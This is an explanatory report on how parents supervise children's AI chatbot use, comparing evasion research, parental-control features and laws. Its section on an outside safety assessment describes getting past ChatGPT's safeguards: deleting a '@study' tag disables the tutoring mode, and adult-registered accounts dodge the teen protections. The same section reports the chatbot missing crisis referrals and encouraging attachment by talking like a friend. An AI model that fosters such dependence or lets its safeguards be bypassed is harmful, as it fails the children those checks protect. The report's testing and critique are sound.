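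A child can seek privacy, keep secrets and evade checks at the same time. For example, a girl may have a second account that her parents don't know about. If it contains nothing worse than complaints about a friend, she is evading checks to protect her privacy. A parent who finds the account learns how she hides things, but not whether she is in danger.

If a parent doesn't know about a chat, the child hasn't necessarily hidden it. The emotional chats that parents overlook in *What Parents Can See* may be in a log that the child has left open.

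Adolescents keep secrets for several reasons, including to avoid disapproval, to feel independent and to protect their privacy, and research on secrecy doesn't always separate them. In *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues (2020) studied 1,087 adolescents from 12 cultural groups in nine countries, at ages 13 and 15. Secrecy was associated with problems such as aggression and misconduct in every group, but a high secrecy score doesn't show why an adolescent keeps secrets. Biernesser and colleagues describe some secret-keeping as typical of adolescence, particularly when a teenager expects to get into trouble for telling.

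### Does monitoring make children hide?

Critics of monitoring often say that it drives children to hide what they do. The argument has four steps:

1. The child notices the monitoring.
2. The child judges it illegitimate.
3. The child has a way to avoid it.
4. The child therefore hides more and tells the parent less.

If every step holds, a mother who starts reading her son's chats could end up knowing less about him than before.

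Parents who secretly check a child's chats can expose the checking by using what they find. A father who reads about diet pills in his daughter's chat and asks her about them that evening has probably given himself away. Children can also feel watched when nobody is reading anything. After Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, one teenager told the country's online safety regulator that the rules felt "like I am being monitored closely".

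Whether a child thinks monitoring is legitimate depends partly on what it covers. The psychologist Judith Smetana and others have found that adolescents mostly accept their parents' authority over safety and harm to other people, but less over matters they consider personal, such as friendships and diary entries. A chat log can contain all of these. A 15-year-old might accept that her mother can check for sexual role-play but object when the same check exposes her feelings about a classmate.

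Most adolescents do not object to monitoring as such. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* (Cottrell, Rishel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey from 2009 to 2011 in which 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 in West Virginia compared their parents with a "good parent". On telephone use, 69.1% thought their parents monitored them about the right amount, 23.8% wanted less monitoring and 5.5% wanted more. More adolescents wanted less monitoring of their phone use than of any of the other eight areas, which included schoolwork, health and mood. Younger adolescents were more satisfied than older ones. Because of its dates, the survey does not cover parents reading conversations with an AI.

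In a survey by Cottrell and colleagues, adolescents who wanted more monitoring told their parents the least and took the most risks, perhaps because some had parents who paid them little attention. This counts against the idea that less monitoring always brings more openness. But the survey was cross-sectional, and its grouping of adolescents is doubtful. Adolescents counted as satisfied overall only if they answered "about the same" in all nine areas. Only 61.5% gave that answer for schoolwork, yet the satisfied group included 73%.

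A child who judges a check illegitimate may also feel reactance, an urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. It could lead a teenager to chat more with a forbidden companion, or to keep chatting in secret. Geurts used reactance to explain why strict rules seemed to backfire with older adolescents. But if rules commonly provoked reactance, problems should have grown after parents added rules, and they did not in the three-year Dutch study by Geurts, Vossen and colleagues. Reactance is therefore a plausible response for some teenagers, but not an expected result of every rule.

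The third step is easy to satisfy for a teenager with a private phone and harder for a 9-year-old who has only the family laptop. A teenager can delete a chat, use another account or borrow a friend's phone, and some of these require no technical skill.

The strongest evidence for the last step comes from Skyler Hawk and colleagues' 2013 study of Dutch adolescents. Adolescents who felt that their parents invaded their privacy became more secretive over time, and their parents came to know less about them. Prying in order to learn more may therefore be counterproductive.

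However, Hawk and colleagues measured whether adolescents felt invaded, not whether their parents monitored them. A boy who has agreed that his mother can read his chats might not feel invaded. The result supports a warning against monitoring that a child finds intrusive, but not against all monitoring. Similarly, the Swedish study that followed adolescents from age 13 found that rules requiring them to tell their parents where they were going had no effect on how much they disclosed.

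Monitoring could make some children hide their AI use while informing most parents, because a child must notice the monitoring, object to it and have another account or device. Suppose 100 parents start reading chats openly and all the children notice. If 24 children object, and 16 of those have another account or device, 16 parents may see less than before and 84 may see more. The 24 is close to the share in West Virginia who wanted less monitoring of their phone use, but the other numbers are invented. The average parent would learn more, but the 16 who hide could include the children with the most to hide.

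### When the hiding came first

Reverse causation is possible here too. A mother may open her son's chat log because he has become vague about his evenings.

Longitudinal studies only partly support this explanation. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study in which secrecy and parents' questions were correlated at the same point in time, but neither predicted the other later. In their own 12-group study, adolescents' disclosure predicted how actively their parents later communicated with them, as in the Swedish study. Parents may therefore ask fewer questions when a child discloses less, whereas this explanation predicts that they would ask more.

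But asking children about their AI use is different from checking their chats. A father who gets only shrugs may stop asking and start reading the chats, and a study that measured only his questions would record less monitoring. To find out whether checking or hiding comes first, researchers would have to ask families every few weeks when a parent first checked the chats and when the child first hid one.

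Checking and hiding could also have a common cause, such as a bad relationship between parent and child. Or each could lead to more of the other, as when a vague answer leads to a check, the check to a deleted chat, and the deleted chat to closer checking. What a parent should do next depends on which came first. If the checks caused the hiding, agreeing to stop them might make the child more open again. If the child was already hiding a relationship with a chatbot, the parent who stopped checking would lose access to the chats without gaining the child's trust.

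Intrusive checking probably does make some teenagers more secretive. The evidence that limited, openly agreed checking does so is much weaker.

### After Australia's under-16 rules

Australia has provided a large test of how children respond to restrictions, though on social media rather than chatbots. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator's *Early days, early insights* (eSafety Commissioner, 2026) compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave shortly before the rules began and about three months after.

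| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent unaware of social media use, among children who used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parent unaware of AI chatbot use, among children who used one | 39.3% | 31.9% (change not significant) |

About 13% of all the children had lost every account they held on the restricted platforms. Most of these children (10% of the whole sample) still used the platforms without an account of their own, for example by watching videos without logging in. That does not break the rules, but it could leave parents with less to supervise because they no longer have a child's account to follow.

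Most children who kept an account had not needed to do anything elaborate. Half said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older. Some may have entered a false age years before the rules existed. Only 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one, and 10.9% had a parent's help getting round the rules (children could give several reasons). The eSafety Commissioner mainly blames weak enforcement by the platforms. Treating every remaining account as evasion would therefore exaggerate how many children tried to get round the rules.

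The fall in parents' awareness matters more for supervision at home. It was largest among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, 49.1% of whom were unaware, up from 35.4%. Some children may have started hiding their use, and one parent said a child had gone back to the apps "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may have assumed that the law had worked. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds also reported fewer arguments about social media, but their children did not report a similar fall, so some parents may have argued less because they saw less of their children's use.

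Among parents whose children used social media, the share who definitely knew about it fell from 67.6% to 52.2%. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the rules caused this. The share also fell for online video games, from 80.7% to 69.1%, although the rules were about social media. It hardly changed for messaging and AI chatbots. Something besides the rules may have made parents less certain about what their children did, at least for games.

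Later figures also show that removing accounts does not necessarily stop use. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024, though the sample is small and the two groups could have differed in other ways. Both reports can be right, since a teenager can lose an Instagram account and keep one on YouTube.

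How often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions did not change significantly in the first three months under the rules. For a parent thinking of banning an AI companion, the risk is that a ban can leave parents less aware of what children do, even if it changes little about their behaviour. A parent's own ban might work better than these rules because the parent can see the child's phone, but the child would also have more reason to hide their use from that parent.

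### After Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors

Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that Character.AI would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Measurements of what those teenagers did next are harder to find than the Australian measurements.

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, describe the company's age enforcement as weak and report anecdotally that young people still gain access, citing TikTok posts in which young people share characters and funny conversations. These posts can't show how many minors kept using the app, and some may predate the change.

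In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. Some users supported limits for minors, but others felt that suddenly losing access took away a way to cope. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent grief or distress.

Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, with age judged from the text, about 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. The search also favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the users it found were probably more upset than most. The posts can't show what share of minors stopped, gave a false age or moved to another chatbot.

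Device records could help answer this. Maheux and colleagues' data on children's AI apps ended in April 2025, but the same method could track the same children before and after November 2025. It would detect a switch from Character.AI to the ChatGPT app, but not to a chatbot in a web browser.

Some remaining users may face another sudden loss. The company behind Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and sought a buyer. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) explained that the platform was still running but would close if no suitable bid came. If it closed, a boy who had kept his relationship with a character secret would have to explain to his parents why he was upset, or hide his distress from them as well.

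### Evasion under other kinds of supervision

The Australian survey measured how children kept their accounts. Evidence about other kinds of supervision is less direct and comes mostly from studies of phones, computers or social media.

| Supervision | Evidence related to hiding | The simplest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Some Australian children used restricted platforms without their parents' knowledge; restrictions led to secret accounts in some families that Biernesser and colleagues interviewed | Use another account or device |
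| Covert checking | About a quarter of parents in Burke and colleagues' survey thought a suicide alert had damaged the child's trust; the survey did not measure evasion | None needed until the child finds out |
| Open monitoring | One depressed adolescent talked more openly after sharing passwords; one parent thought a daughter wrote less where relatives could read it | Delete a chat or leave things out |
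| Shared-room rules | NetFamilyNews suggested that sharing a computer led teenagers to move to phones | Wait until nobody is there |

These findings aren't enough to rank the approaches, because the studies covered different questions and different families. The evidence of evasion is most detailed for restriction, but that doesn't show that restriction causes the most evasion.

Covert checking may only delay a child's efforts to hide things. A girl who finds a monitoring app that her father never mentioned learns that he reads her chats and that he concealed it, and both are reasons to stop confiding in him. Some apps also give signs that monitoring is on, so a parent can't count on secrecy.

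A shared-room rule is unusual because a child can defeat its purpose without breaking it. A boy who waits until his parents go out and then chats with an AI companion in the kitchen has still obeyed a rule against using one in his bedroom.

### A child's privacy and a parent's duty to protect

Even if monitoring did not lead children to hide anything, a parent would still need a good reason to read a child's private chats. In General Comment No. 25 (2021), on children's rights in the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepts that parents may monitor what children do online, but says the monitoring should be "proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities".

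"Proportionate" means that the intrusion should fit the danger. "Evolving capacities" refers to a child's growing ability to understand risks and make decisions. Under these two principles, a parent may sit beside a 7-year-old for every chat but needs a stronger reason to read everything a capable 16-year-old writes. The comment addresses governments and does not set rules for families, and it gives no age at which a parent must stop checking.

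The case for privacy is partly practical. The comment warns that monitoring technology can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking for sensitive information. Adolescents also need some privacy to try out opinions and describe feelings without explaining each one to a parent.

The case for protection is that children may not recognise a danger, and parents are responsible for them when they don't. A chatbot also differs from a diary in that it replies. If the girl writes to it about her lunch break, its reply could encourage her to stop eating. Her parents have a stronger claim to know how the chatbot behaves than to read every feeling she describes to it. They can learn something about its behaviour without opening her log, by trying it themselves or using it with her.

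A parent can therefore start with the least intrusive step that could address the particular worry. For the girl with the diary-like chats, an occasional conversation may be enough. The boy with the secret girlfriend has lied, so his mother has a reason to ask more, but if she reads the chats, she should look for things such as sexual content or pressure to cut himself off from friends. The girl with the second account should get a chance to explain it before her mother demands the password. If she wanted somewhere to complain about her mother, a new agreement about Sundays may help more than another search.

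Keeping a chat private from parents doesn't keep it private from the company. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that Character.AI's bankruptcy raised questions about what would happen to millions of users' private conversations. Parents who agree not to read a child's chats still need to tell the child that other people might be able to read them.

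### When a child may be suicidal

A credible sign that a child may attempt suicide justifies more intrusion than a general worry about AI. The possible harm is irreversible, and many young people with suicidal thoughts never tell their parents.

Even when a child may be at risk of suicide, reading the chats shouldn't come first. A mother who sees fresh cuts on her son's arm can ask him directly about suicide, stay with him, remove dangerous items and get urgent professional help. If he won't answer, his chats might show whether he has a plan or has named a time. A log without such messages does not mean he is safe, because he may have deleted them or never typed them.

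Normally a parent should tell the child before checking. In an immediate emergency, a parent may need to look first and explain afterwards, since a warning could give the child time to delete something important. The explanation still matters because the child will need to talk to that parent after the crisis. The family and a clinician can then agree on what the parent will check, for how long, and what would end the checks. Without an end date, a justified emergency check can become permanent surveillance of a teenager who has recovered.

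### When a parent is the danger

Monitoring can be dangerous when the parent is abusive. A girl might ask a chatbot whether what her stepfather does to her is a crime, or a gay boy might ask where he could stay if his father threw him out. If the stepfather or father reads the chat, the child could face more violence or lose the chance to get help. General Comment No. 25 recognises that protecting a child's privacy may be vital when a parent threatens the child's safety.

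In such a home, secrecy and evasion can be reasonable ways for a child to protect themselves. The girl would still score as secretive on a questionnaire, and a parent could cite her second account as proof that she needs closer monitoring. A teacher or doctor who hears this complaint from a parent should ask what the girl is afraid her parents will see before helping them monitor her.

But the chatbot can't remove her from danger. She needs an adult outside the home who can act, such as a teacher, doctor or child protection worker, and a safe way to reach that adult. Software that alerts her stepfather when she searches for a helpline could cut her off from that help.

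A suicidal child may also live in an unsafe home. Alerting the parents could save a boy whose parents would take him to hospital, but it could put another boy in greater danger if his father's violence is the reason he wants to die. The two boys may type almost identical words, so a system that reads only those words may not be able to tell the cases apart. A rule of always alerting parents, or of never alerting them, would fail one of the boys. Reviewers who see signs of abuse need another safe adult or a child protection service to contact.

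## Product features that support each kind of supervision

Families can agree on who may look at a child's chats, but the chatbot's maker decides how much its parental controls show. A mother who wants to know only which topics her son discusses can see a list of them on Meta AI. ChatGPT's controls don't include such a list, so she would have to ask him or read the chats on his phone.

### What parents can see and change

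The table compares four products. The ChatGPT and Meta AI columns describe controls as of late 2026. The other two mostly describe controls that were in place by 2025 and may have changed since. Parents manage Gemini, Google's chatbot, through an app called Family Link.

| | ChatGPT for Teens | Meta AI | Gemini | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | No | Yes, for the past seven days | No | No, but a weekly email names the most-used characters |
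| Time spent | No | For each app as a whole | For the app, on a supervised device | Yes, in the weekly email |
| Full text of chats | No | No | No | No |
| Quiet hours | Parent can block set hours | Parent can schedule breaks and set daily limits | Parent can schedule downtime for the device | No |
| Main defaults | Sensitive-content safeguard on; quiet hours off | Content setting for ages 13 and over | Parent's consent required | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
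| Can the teenager end supervision? | Yes, and OpenAI tells the parent | Not covered in Meta's announcement | Only with a parent's approval, under a change Google announced in January 2026 | The teenager decides whether to add a parent's email address |

None of the four gives parents the full text of a chat, so a parent who wants to read it still needs the child's phone or password.

On ChatGPT, a parent with a linked account can switch off voice, image generation, memory of earlier chats, and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. All four are on by default, and the teenager can't change them while the accounts are linked. The parent can also set quiet hours, such as 11 pm to 6 am, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, but the controls include no record of when or how long the teenager chats.

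Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a tab that shows parents the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past week, such as school, entertainment, or health and wellbeing. Tapping a topic shows narrower categories, such as fitness, physical health and mental health under health and wellbeing. The list includes questions that Meta AI declined to answer, which may be the ones a parent most needs to know about.

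The labels are still so broad that a boy who asks how to sleep better before an exam and one who asks whether life is worth living could both appear under mental health. Each list also covers only one app, so a parent may have to check Instagram and Messenger separately. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta has since extended the lists to its stand-alone Meta AI app. In that app, parents can also move a teenager from the default setting to a stricter one called Limited Content.

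Meta judged a topic label insufficient for suicide and self-harm, and said in April that it was developing alerts. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) covered Meta's announcement in July.

Time limits on Meta's products apply to whole apps. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) describes daily limits as low as 15 minutes. Watching videos and using the chatbot count toward the same limit, so a teen could spend all of the allotted time on either.

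The companies also differ in their default settings at night. Meta turns on a sleep mode for teenagers on Facebook from 10 pm to 7 am, but it only mutes notifications and shows a reminder to close the app. ChatGPT's quiet hours are much stricter, but they stay off until a parent links an account and chooses the hours. A weak default may help more children than a strict setting that few parents turn on, though neither company has published the figures needed to compare them.

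All of these tools depend on families using them. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because parents don't understand them or don't adopt them. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but gives no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 65%.

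When a teenager unlinks from a parent on ChatGPT, the parent's settings stop applying and the alerts stop. A link that the teenager couldn't end would be dangerous in a home where the parent is the threat, though parents may see the ability to unlink as a loophole. As a compromise, OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks. This helps if the teenager wants to chat at 3 am, but it could expose a teenager who is hiding from an abusive stepfather.

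### OpenAI's reasons and Common Sense Media's criticisms

OpenAI could show parents the topics of their teenagers' AI conversations, as Meta does. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company says it tells parents only about serious situations, to respect teenagers' privacy and encourage conversations offline. It also argues that teenagers should have access to AI with protections made for their age, and that keeping them away from it until adulthood would be like having kept an earlier generation off the internet. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes the settings as optional, so that each family can choose.

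The privacy argument is reasonable, since many questions teenagers want to keep from their parents put nobody in danger. But the design makes parents depend on the alerts, which have often failed to arrive in outside tests. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping teenagers as users, so its case for access deserves some scepticism.

The company adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This figure is weak evidence about risk, because it includes a boy who asks about photosynthesis on Monday and confides in ChatGPT every other night that week.

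Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute disagrees with OpenAI about whether the protections are good enough to justify access. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment that also tested the alerts, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to pause marketing it. A year earlier, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and unacceptable only for mental health support.

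Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and its messages were about half as long as before, which the institute considers mostly good for teenagers in a crisis. But it gave no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that one was needed. It still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

Study hours, a parental control in ChatGPT, can fail without the parent finding out. The parent picks a period, such as 4 pm to 7 pm, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT turns on this mode by putting the tag "@study" in front of the teenager's message. When testers deleted the tag, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even with study hours on, 43% of responses to a 13-year-old's account came with a menu that included "Show me the answer".

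OpenAI had also promised reminders that would steer teenagers away from shortcuts. With the tutoring mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of the institute's tests, and ChatGPT then did the homework in all 80 of them. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80%. The institute accepts that OpenAI's help pages correctly describe study hours as a choice of how chats start. But a parent who mistakes study hours for a lock probably won't find out, because parents can't see the chats.

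The age checks are a more basic weakness. OpenAI says it can estimate from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A child who enters a false birth year may therefore get none of the protections.

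The before-and-after comparisons are less certain than the other findings. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and August and again from late August to late September, so a change in the underlying model, rather than the teenage version, could explain a difference between the two rounds. The institute did not measure how closely its graders agreed, and it did not test voice. These limits hardly affect the findings on study hours and false ages, since anyone with an account can repeat those tests.

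### What parents say they want to see

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) asked parents what they want parental controls to do. Parents often don't know what children ask chatbots, so the researchers gave them examples to react to.

They produced the examples in stages. One AI agent wrote a question in the voice of an invented child aged 6 to 18, a second wrote the chatbot's reply, and a third threw out duplicates. This gave 160 exchanges, which the researchers cut by hand to 66. Four parents then rated how realistic and how concerning each one was. The researchers kept those that seemed realistic and on which the parents disagreed, then dropped three that worried nobody. That left 12, including:

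- a child who asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught
- a child who wants only perfect scores and no mistakes in class
- a child who asks what happens if the stove is left on
- a child who types "I love you", to which the chatbot replies warmly

Another 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 looked at these exchanges in random order during 45-minute interviews. Most got through only some of them. When an exchange concerned them, parents explained why, said how they would change the reply, and said whether and how they would want to be told about it.

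Parents worried most about what the child had asked. Twenty of the 24 raised the possibility that the child meant harm, whereas 13 objected that the chatbot had missed what the child really meant. A better-behaved chatbot would not remove the first worry, because a parent whose son asks how to secretly light a fire wants to know that he asked, even if ChatGPT refused.

Their wishes about involvement were as follows. Parents could express more than one:

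| What the parent wanted | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert when something concerning came up | 20 |
| The full transcript afterwards | 13 |
| A summary afterwards | 8 |
| To be present while the child used the chatbot | 1 |
| To check in from time to time during use | 1 |

At least nine parents must have wanted both alerts and transcripts (20 + 13 − 24 = 9). They often saw the transcript as something to consult after an alert. One parent said the full exchange would show "where my child is coming from". Neither ChatGPT's alerts nor Meta's topic lists include that exchange.

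Only two parents asked for anything close to ambient visibility or co-use. This doesn't show that parents reject supervising from the same room, because the interviews presented exchanges on a screen, after the fact, and asked how parents would like to be informed. That setup favors answers about reports and alerts.

How parents wanted to be informed depended more on the child than on the scenario. Parents of younger children more often wanted full transcripts, and a few wanted to sit with the child, while parents of older children leaned towards alerts. One parent would have supervised a younger son differently because his personality and interests were different. Most parents kept to the same few preferences across scenarios, although they wanted the chatbot's replies changed in different ways each time. A company could therefore ask parents once how they want to be informed, rather than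 for each subject.

The age pattern comes from very few families, since only four parents had a child aged 6 to 8. The choice of scenarios probably also inflated the demand for alerts, because Driscoll and colleagues had removed exchanges that worried nobody. In a real week, a child may ask 50 questions about fractions and one worrying question about fire. Each scenario was a single question and answer, so the study could not show how parents would want to hear about an attachment that builds over weeks.

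The larger gap is that no children took part. Few parents brought up a child's privacy, and some who did said safety should come first. A 15-year-old might have answered differently. Driscoll and colleagues propose making privacy the default and requiring parents to state why they want access and for how long. In their example, the system alerts a parent, who has a short talk with the child. If the parent needs more access, the child is told, and access returns to the minimum once the worry has passed. Nobody has yet tested this proposal with a family, though it resembles the emergency agreement a clinician might help a family draw up.

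### Matching features to approaches

Companies have built far more features for active monitoring than for ambient visibility or disclosure. The table lists features for each, including some that are only proposals.

| Feature | What it supports | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chat session that parent and child share | Ambient visibility, or co-use if both take part | A small study of joint use with 11 families, without a control group |
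| Replies spoken aloud | Ambient visibility | No known test of whether they protect children |
| Family device or shared account | Ambient visibility | Interviews and surveys, with no comparison of harm from chatbots |
| Topic summaries | Active monitoring | In use on Meta AI; effect on harm unknown |
| Alerts about danger | Active monitoring | Tests of whether alerts arrive, not of whether children come to less harm |
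| Message to the parent after, say, two hours of chatting at night | Active monitoring | Proposal only |
| Suggested questions for parents | Disclosure | In use on Meta AI; no known trial |
| Sharing that the teenager controls | Disclosure | Tried in small studies, mostly with phone apps |

A parent who worries that a warm voice will make a child more attached to the chatbot can turn off voice on ChatGPT, but that also removes the only form of chat that someone across the room could follow. Voice is probably worth keeping for a 9-year-old who asks about dinosaurs in the kitchen, but it lets a parent overhear much less when the user is a lonely 14-year-old with headphones.

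A time threshold would be easy to build and could reveal problems that topic summaries miss. The experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed saw time spent as the clearest early sign of trouble, and an alert reading "more than two hours after midnight this week" would not show parents anything the child wrote. Parents would still get false alarms, for instance when a girl studies late before an exam, but they can clear those up by asking her a question.

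Meta's suggested questions are the easiest of the disclosure features to use. The Cyberbullying Research Center helped write them, and each comes with advice on how to raise the subject. Parents can open them from the same tab as the topic list, which is sensible because a mother who has just seen "mental health" on the list needs to decide what to say next. But if she asks about mental health ten minutes after looking, her daughter may feel caught out, however gentle the wording.

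A chatbot can also encourage disclosure by sending the child to a person. In Driscoll and colleagues' interviews, 16 parents wanted this, and ten of them wanted the chatbot to refer the child to a parent or to the family's own rules. Some also suggested helplines and school counsellors for children who would not go to a parent. A child whose parent is violent needs these alternatives.

### Joint oversight and self-regulation

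Most parental controls send information only from child to parent. In *From Parental Control to Joint Family Oversight*, Akter, Godfrey and colleagues (2022) built a phone app that let parents and teenagers see each other's installed apps and what those apps could access, such as the camera or location. Either could hide an app from the other or send a comment about one. Nineteen pairs, with teenagers aged 13 to 17, installed and evaluated the app.

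Family members liked being able to see each other's phones and said it helped them talk. They were less interested in the messaging and hiding features. The software treated parents and teenagers equally, but the teenagers felt it was not their place to supervise their parents, even though both groups often thought the parents lacked the technical skill to look after their own phones.

A chatbot version might show parent and child matching weekly summaries of each other's use. A father could see that his son had asked about anxiety, and the son could see that his father had asked about redundancy pay. This could feel fairer, but the families' approval may not carry over to chatbots, because a summary that shows someone's worries reveals far more than a list of installed apps. Some parents would also have good reason to keep their own chats private from their child.

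Self-regulation tools give the teenager the information first. In 2017, Wisniewski and colleagues reviewed 75 Android apps for teenage online safety and found that nearly nine in ten of the apps' features supported parental control, and very few helped teenagers notice a problem or manage it themselves. ChatGPT now has some self-regulation features. A teenager without a linked parent can set quiet hours and study hours, and OpenAI shows teenagers reminders to take a break.

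These tools suit a teenager who already wants to change. A girl who knows she chats too late can lock herself out at 11 pm, and may resent the lock less because she chose it. But a boy who thinks his AI companion loves him sees no problem to fix. A record of his hours could at least give him and a parent something they can both see and discuss, and he could choose to share it without showing the conversations themselves.

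Driscoll and colleagues cite research on older technologies in which heavy reliance on restrictions left children less practised at managing themselves. No one has yet tested whether a break reminder or a self-set limit changes how a teenager uses a chatbot. A company could easily do so by showing the feature to a random half of its teenage users.

### The duty to tell a child

Whether a child knows about supervision depends partly on the law. The UK's Children's Code sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has applied it in full since September 2021. Under the standard on parental controls, a service that offers such controls should explain them to the child in age-appropriate language. If the service lets a parent monitor the child's activity or track their location, it should also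 show the child an "obvious sign", such as a lit icon, while this is happening.

The regulator and the courts take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, but the code is not a statute, and breaking it is not an offence in itself.

Meta launched its topic lists in the UK as well as the United States, so they are a good test of the rule. A 13-year-old who sees a notice about the monitoring only when the accounts are first connected may have forgotten it a year later. A small label beside the chat box, saying that a parent can see topics but not messages, would come closer to meeting the code.

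The rule is harder to apply to alerts. On most days a parent of a ChatGPT user sees nothing, yet automated systems constantly check the teenager's conversations for something to report. A permanent sign would disclose this, but it might also lead a suicidal teenager to type something milder or use another chatbot. A sign that explains the limits ("your parent will not see this chat, but may hear from us if we think your life is in danger") would probably deter fewer teenagers than a bare warning that someone is watching.

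The rule suits deterrence and openness better than covert checking. But it binds only the service, so a father who reads the chats on his daughter's unlocked phone has no duty under the code to tell her. A monitoring app that hides itself from the child, as some do, is much harder to reconcile with the rule.

### Legal duties in California and the EU

California and the EU regulate how chatbots treat minors more than what chatbots show parents. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It requires every operator to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. SB 243 does not require alerts, summaries or any other tool for parents.

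A second Californian law, AB 1043, deals with false ages. From January 2027, the makers of phone and computer operating systems must ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. If a parent sets up the phone and enters the true age, a child could no longer get the adult version of a chatbot just by giving it a false birth year. This would address the problem the institute found with adult-registered accounts, though not for a child who uses an older sibling's laptop.

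In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither provision entitles a parent to see anything. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, tools for parents should supplement safe design, not replace it. Meta AI in Instagram is part of a platform covered by these rules, but the status of stand-alone chatbots is less clear.

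Enforcement cases can impose duties that the statutes lack. In a 2026 agreement with American state attorneys general, Meta agreed that it would encourage parents to set up supervision and would notify them when a teenager links a secondary account. The agreement is about Meta's apps in general, not its chatbot. The notices would make it harder to evade supervision by using a second account, a common tactic, but only if the teenager links the two accounts, which a careful teenager won't do.

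### Chatbots that need less supervision

Parents would have less to supervise if chatbots encouraged less attachment. *"I am here for you"* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared two chatbot styles in an online experiment with 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two versions of a conversation in which a chatbot helped a young person with an everyday social problem. In the relational version, the chatbot spoke in the first person, like a caring friend who would stay around. In the transparent version, it made clear that it was not human and kept to information.

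Adolescents more often preferred the relational version. They found it more human, likeable and trustworthy, and they felt closer to it. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent one.

Adolescents rated the two versions as about equally helpful. If that holds in real use, a company could have a chatbot give the same advice without presenting itself as a friend, and a teenager who wants advice about a quarrel would find it just as useful.

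The adolescents who preferred the relational version also reported worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. They may be the most likely to come to depend on a chatbot, and may also mind most if it becomes less warm. A lonely boy who finds ChatGPT cold may look for a warmer companion app, and his parents would then know even less about his chats. Safer design in one product could therefore shift the risk to another unless the rules cover both.

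The experiment can't show how large this risk is. The adolescents read short transcripts about someone else's problem instead of chatting with an AI themselves, so it measured first impressions rather than attachment. The link with loneliness and anxiety is a correlation. A warm reply may also do a lonely teenager some good, at least in the short term.

OpenAI has adopted part of the transparent style. Its rules for users under 18 bar the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings, but teenagers can still set the chatbot's tone to "friendly" and increase its warmth and enthusiasm. Torney and Radesky see a tension between these rules and settings because a warm voice may affect a teenager whatever the chatbot says about its own nature. The institute later found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as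 one, which supports their concern.

Companies can change a chatbot's tone for every child at once, including those whose parents never open the settings. They could also set an age limit on a friendlier tone or let a linked parent control it, as with voice and image generation. ChatGPT's current list of parental controls includes no setting for tone.
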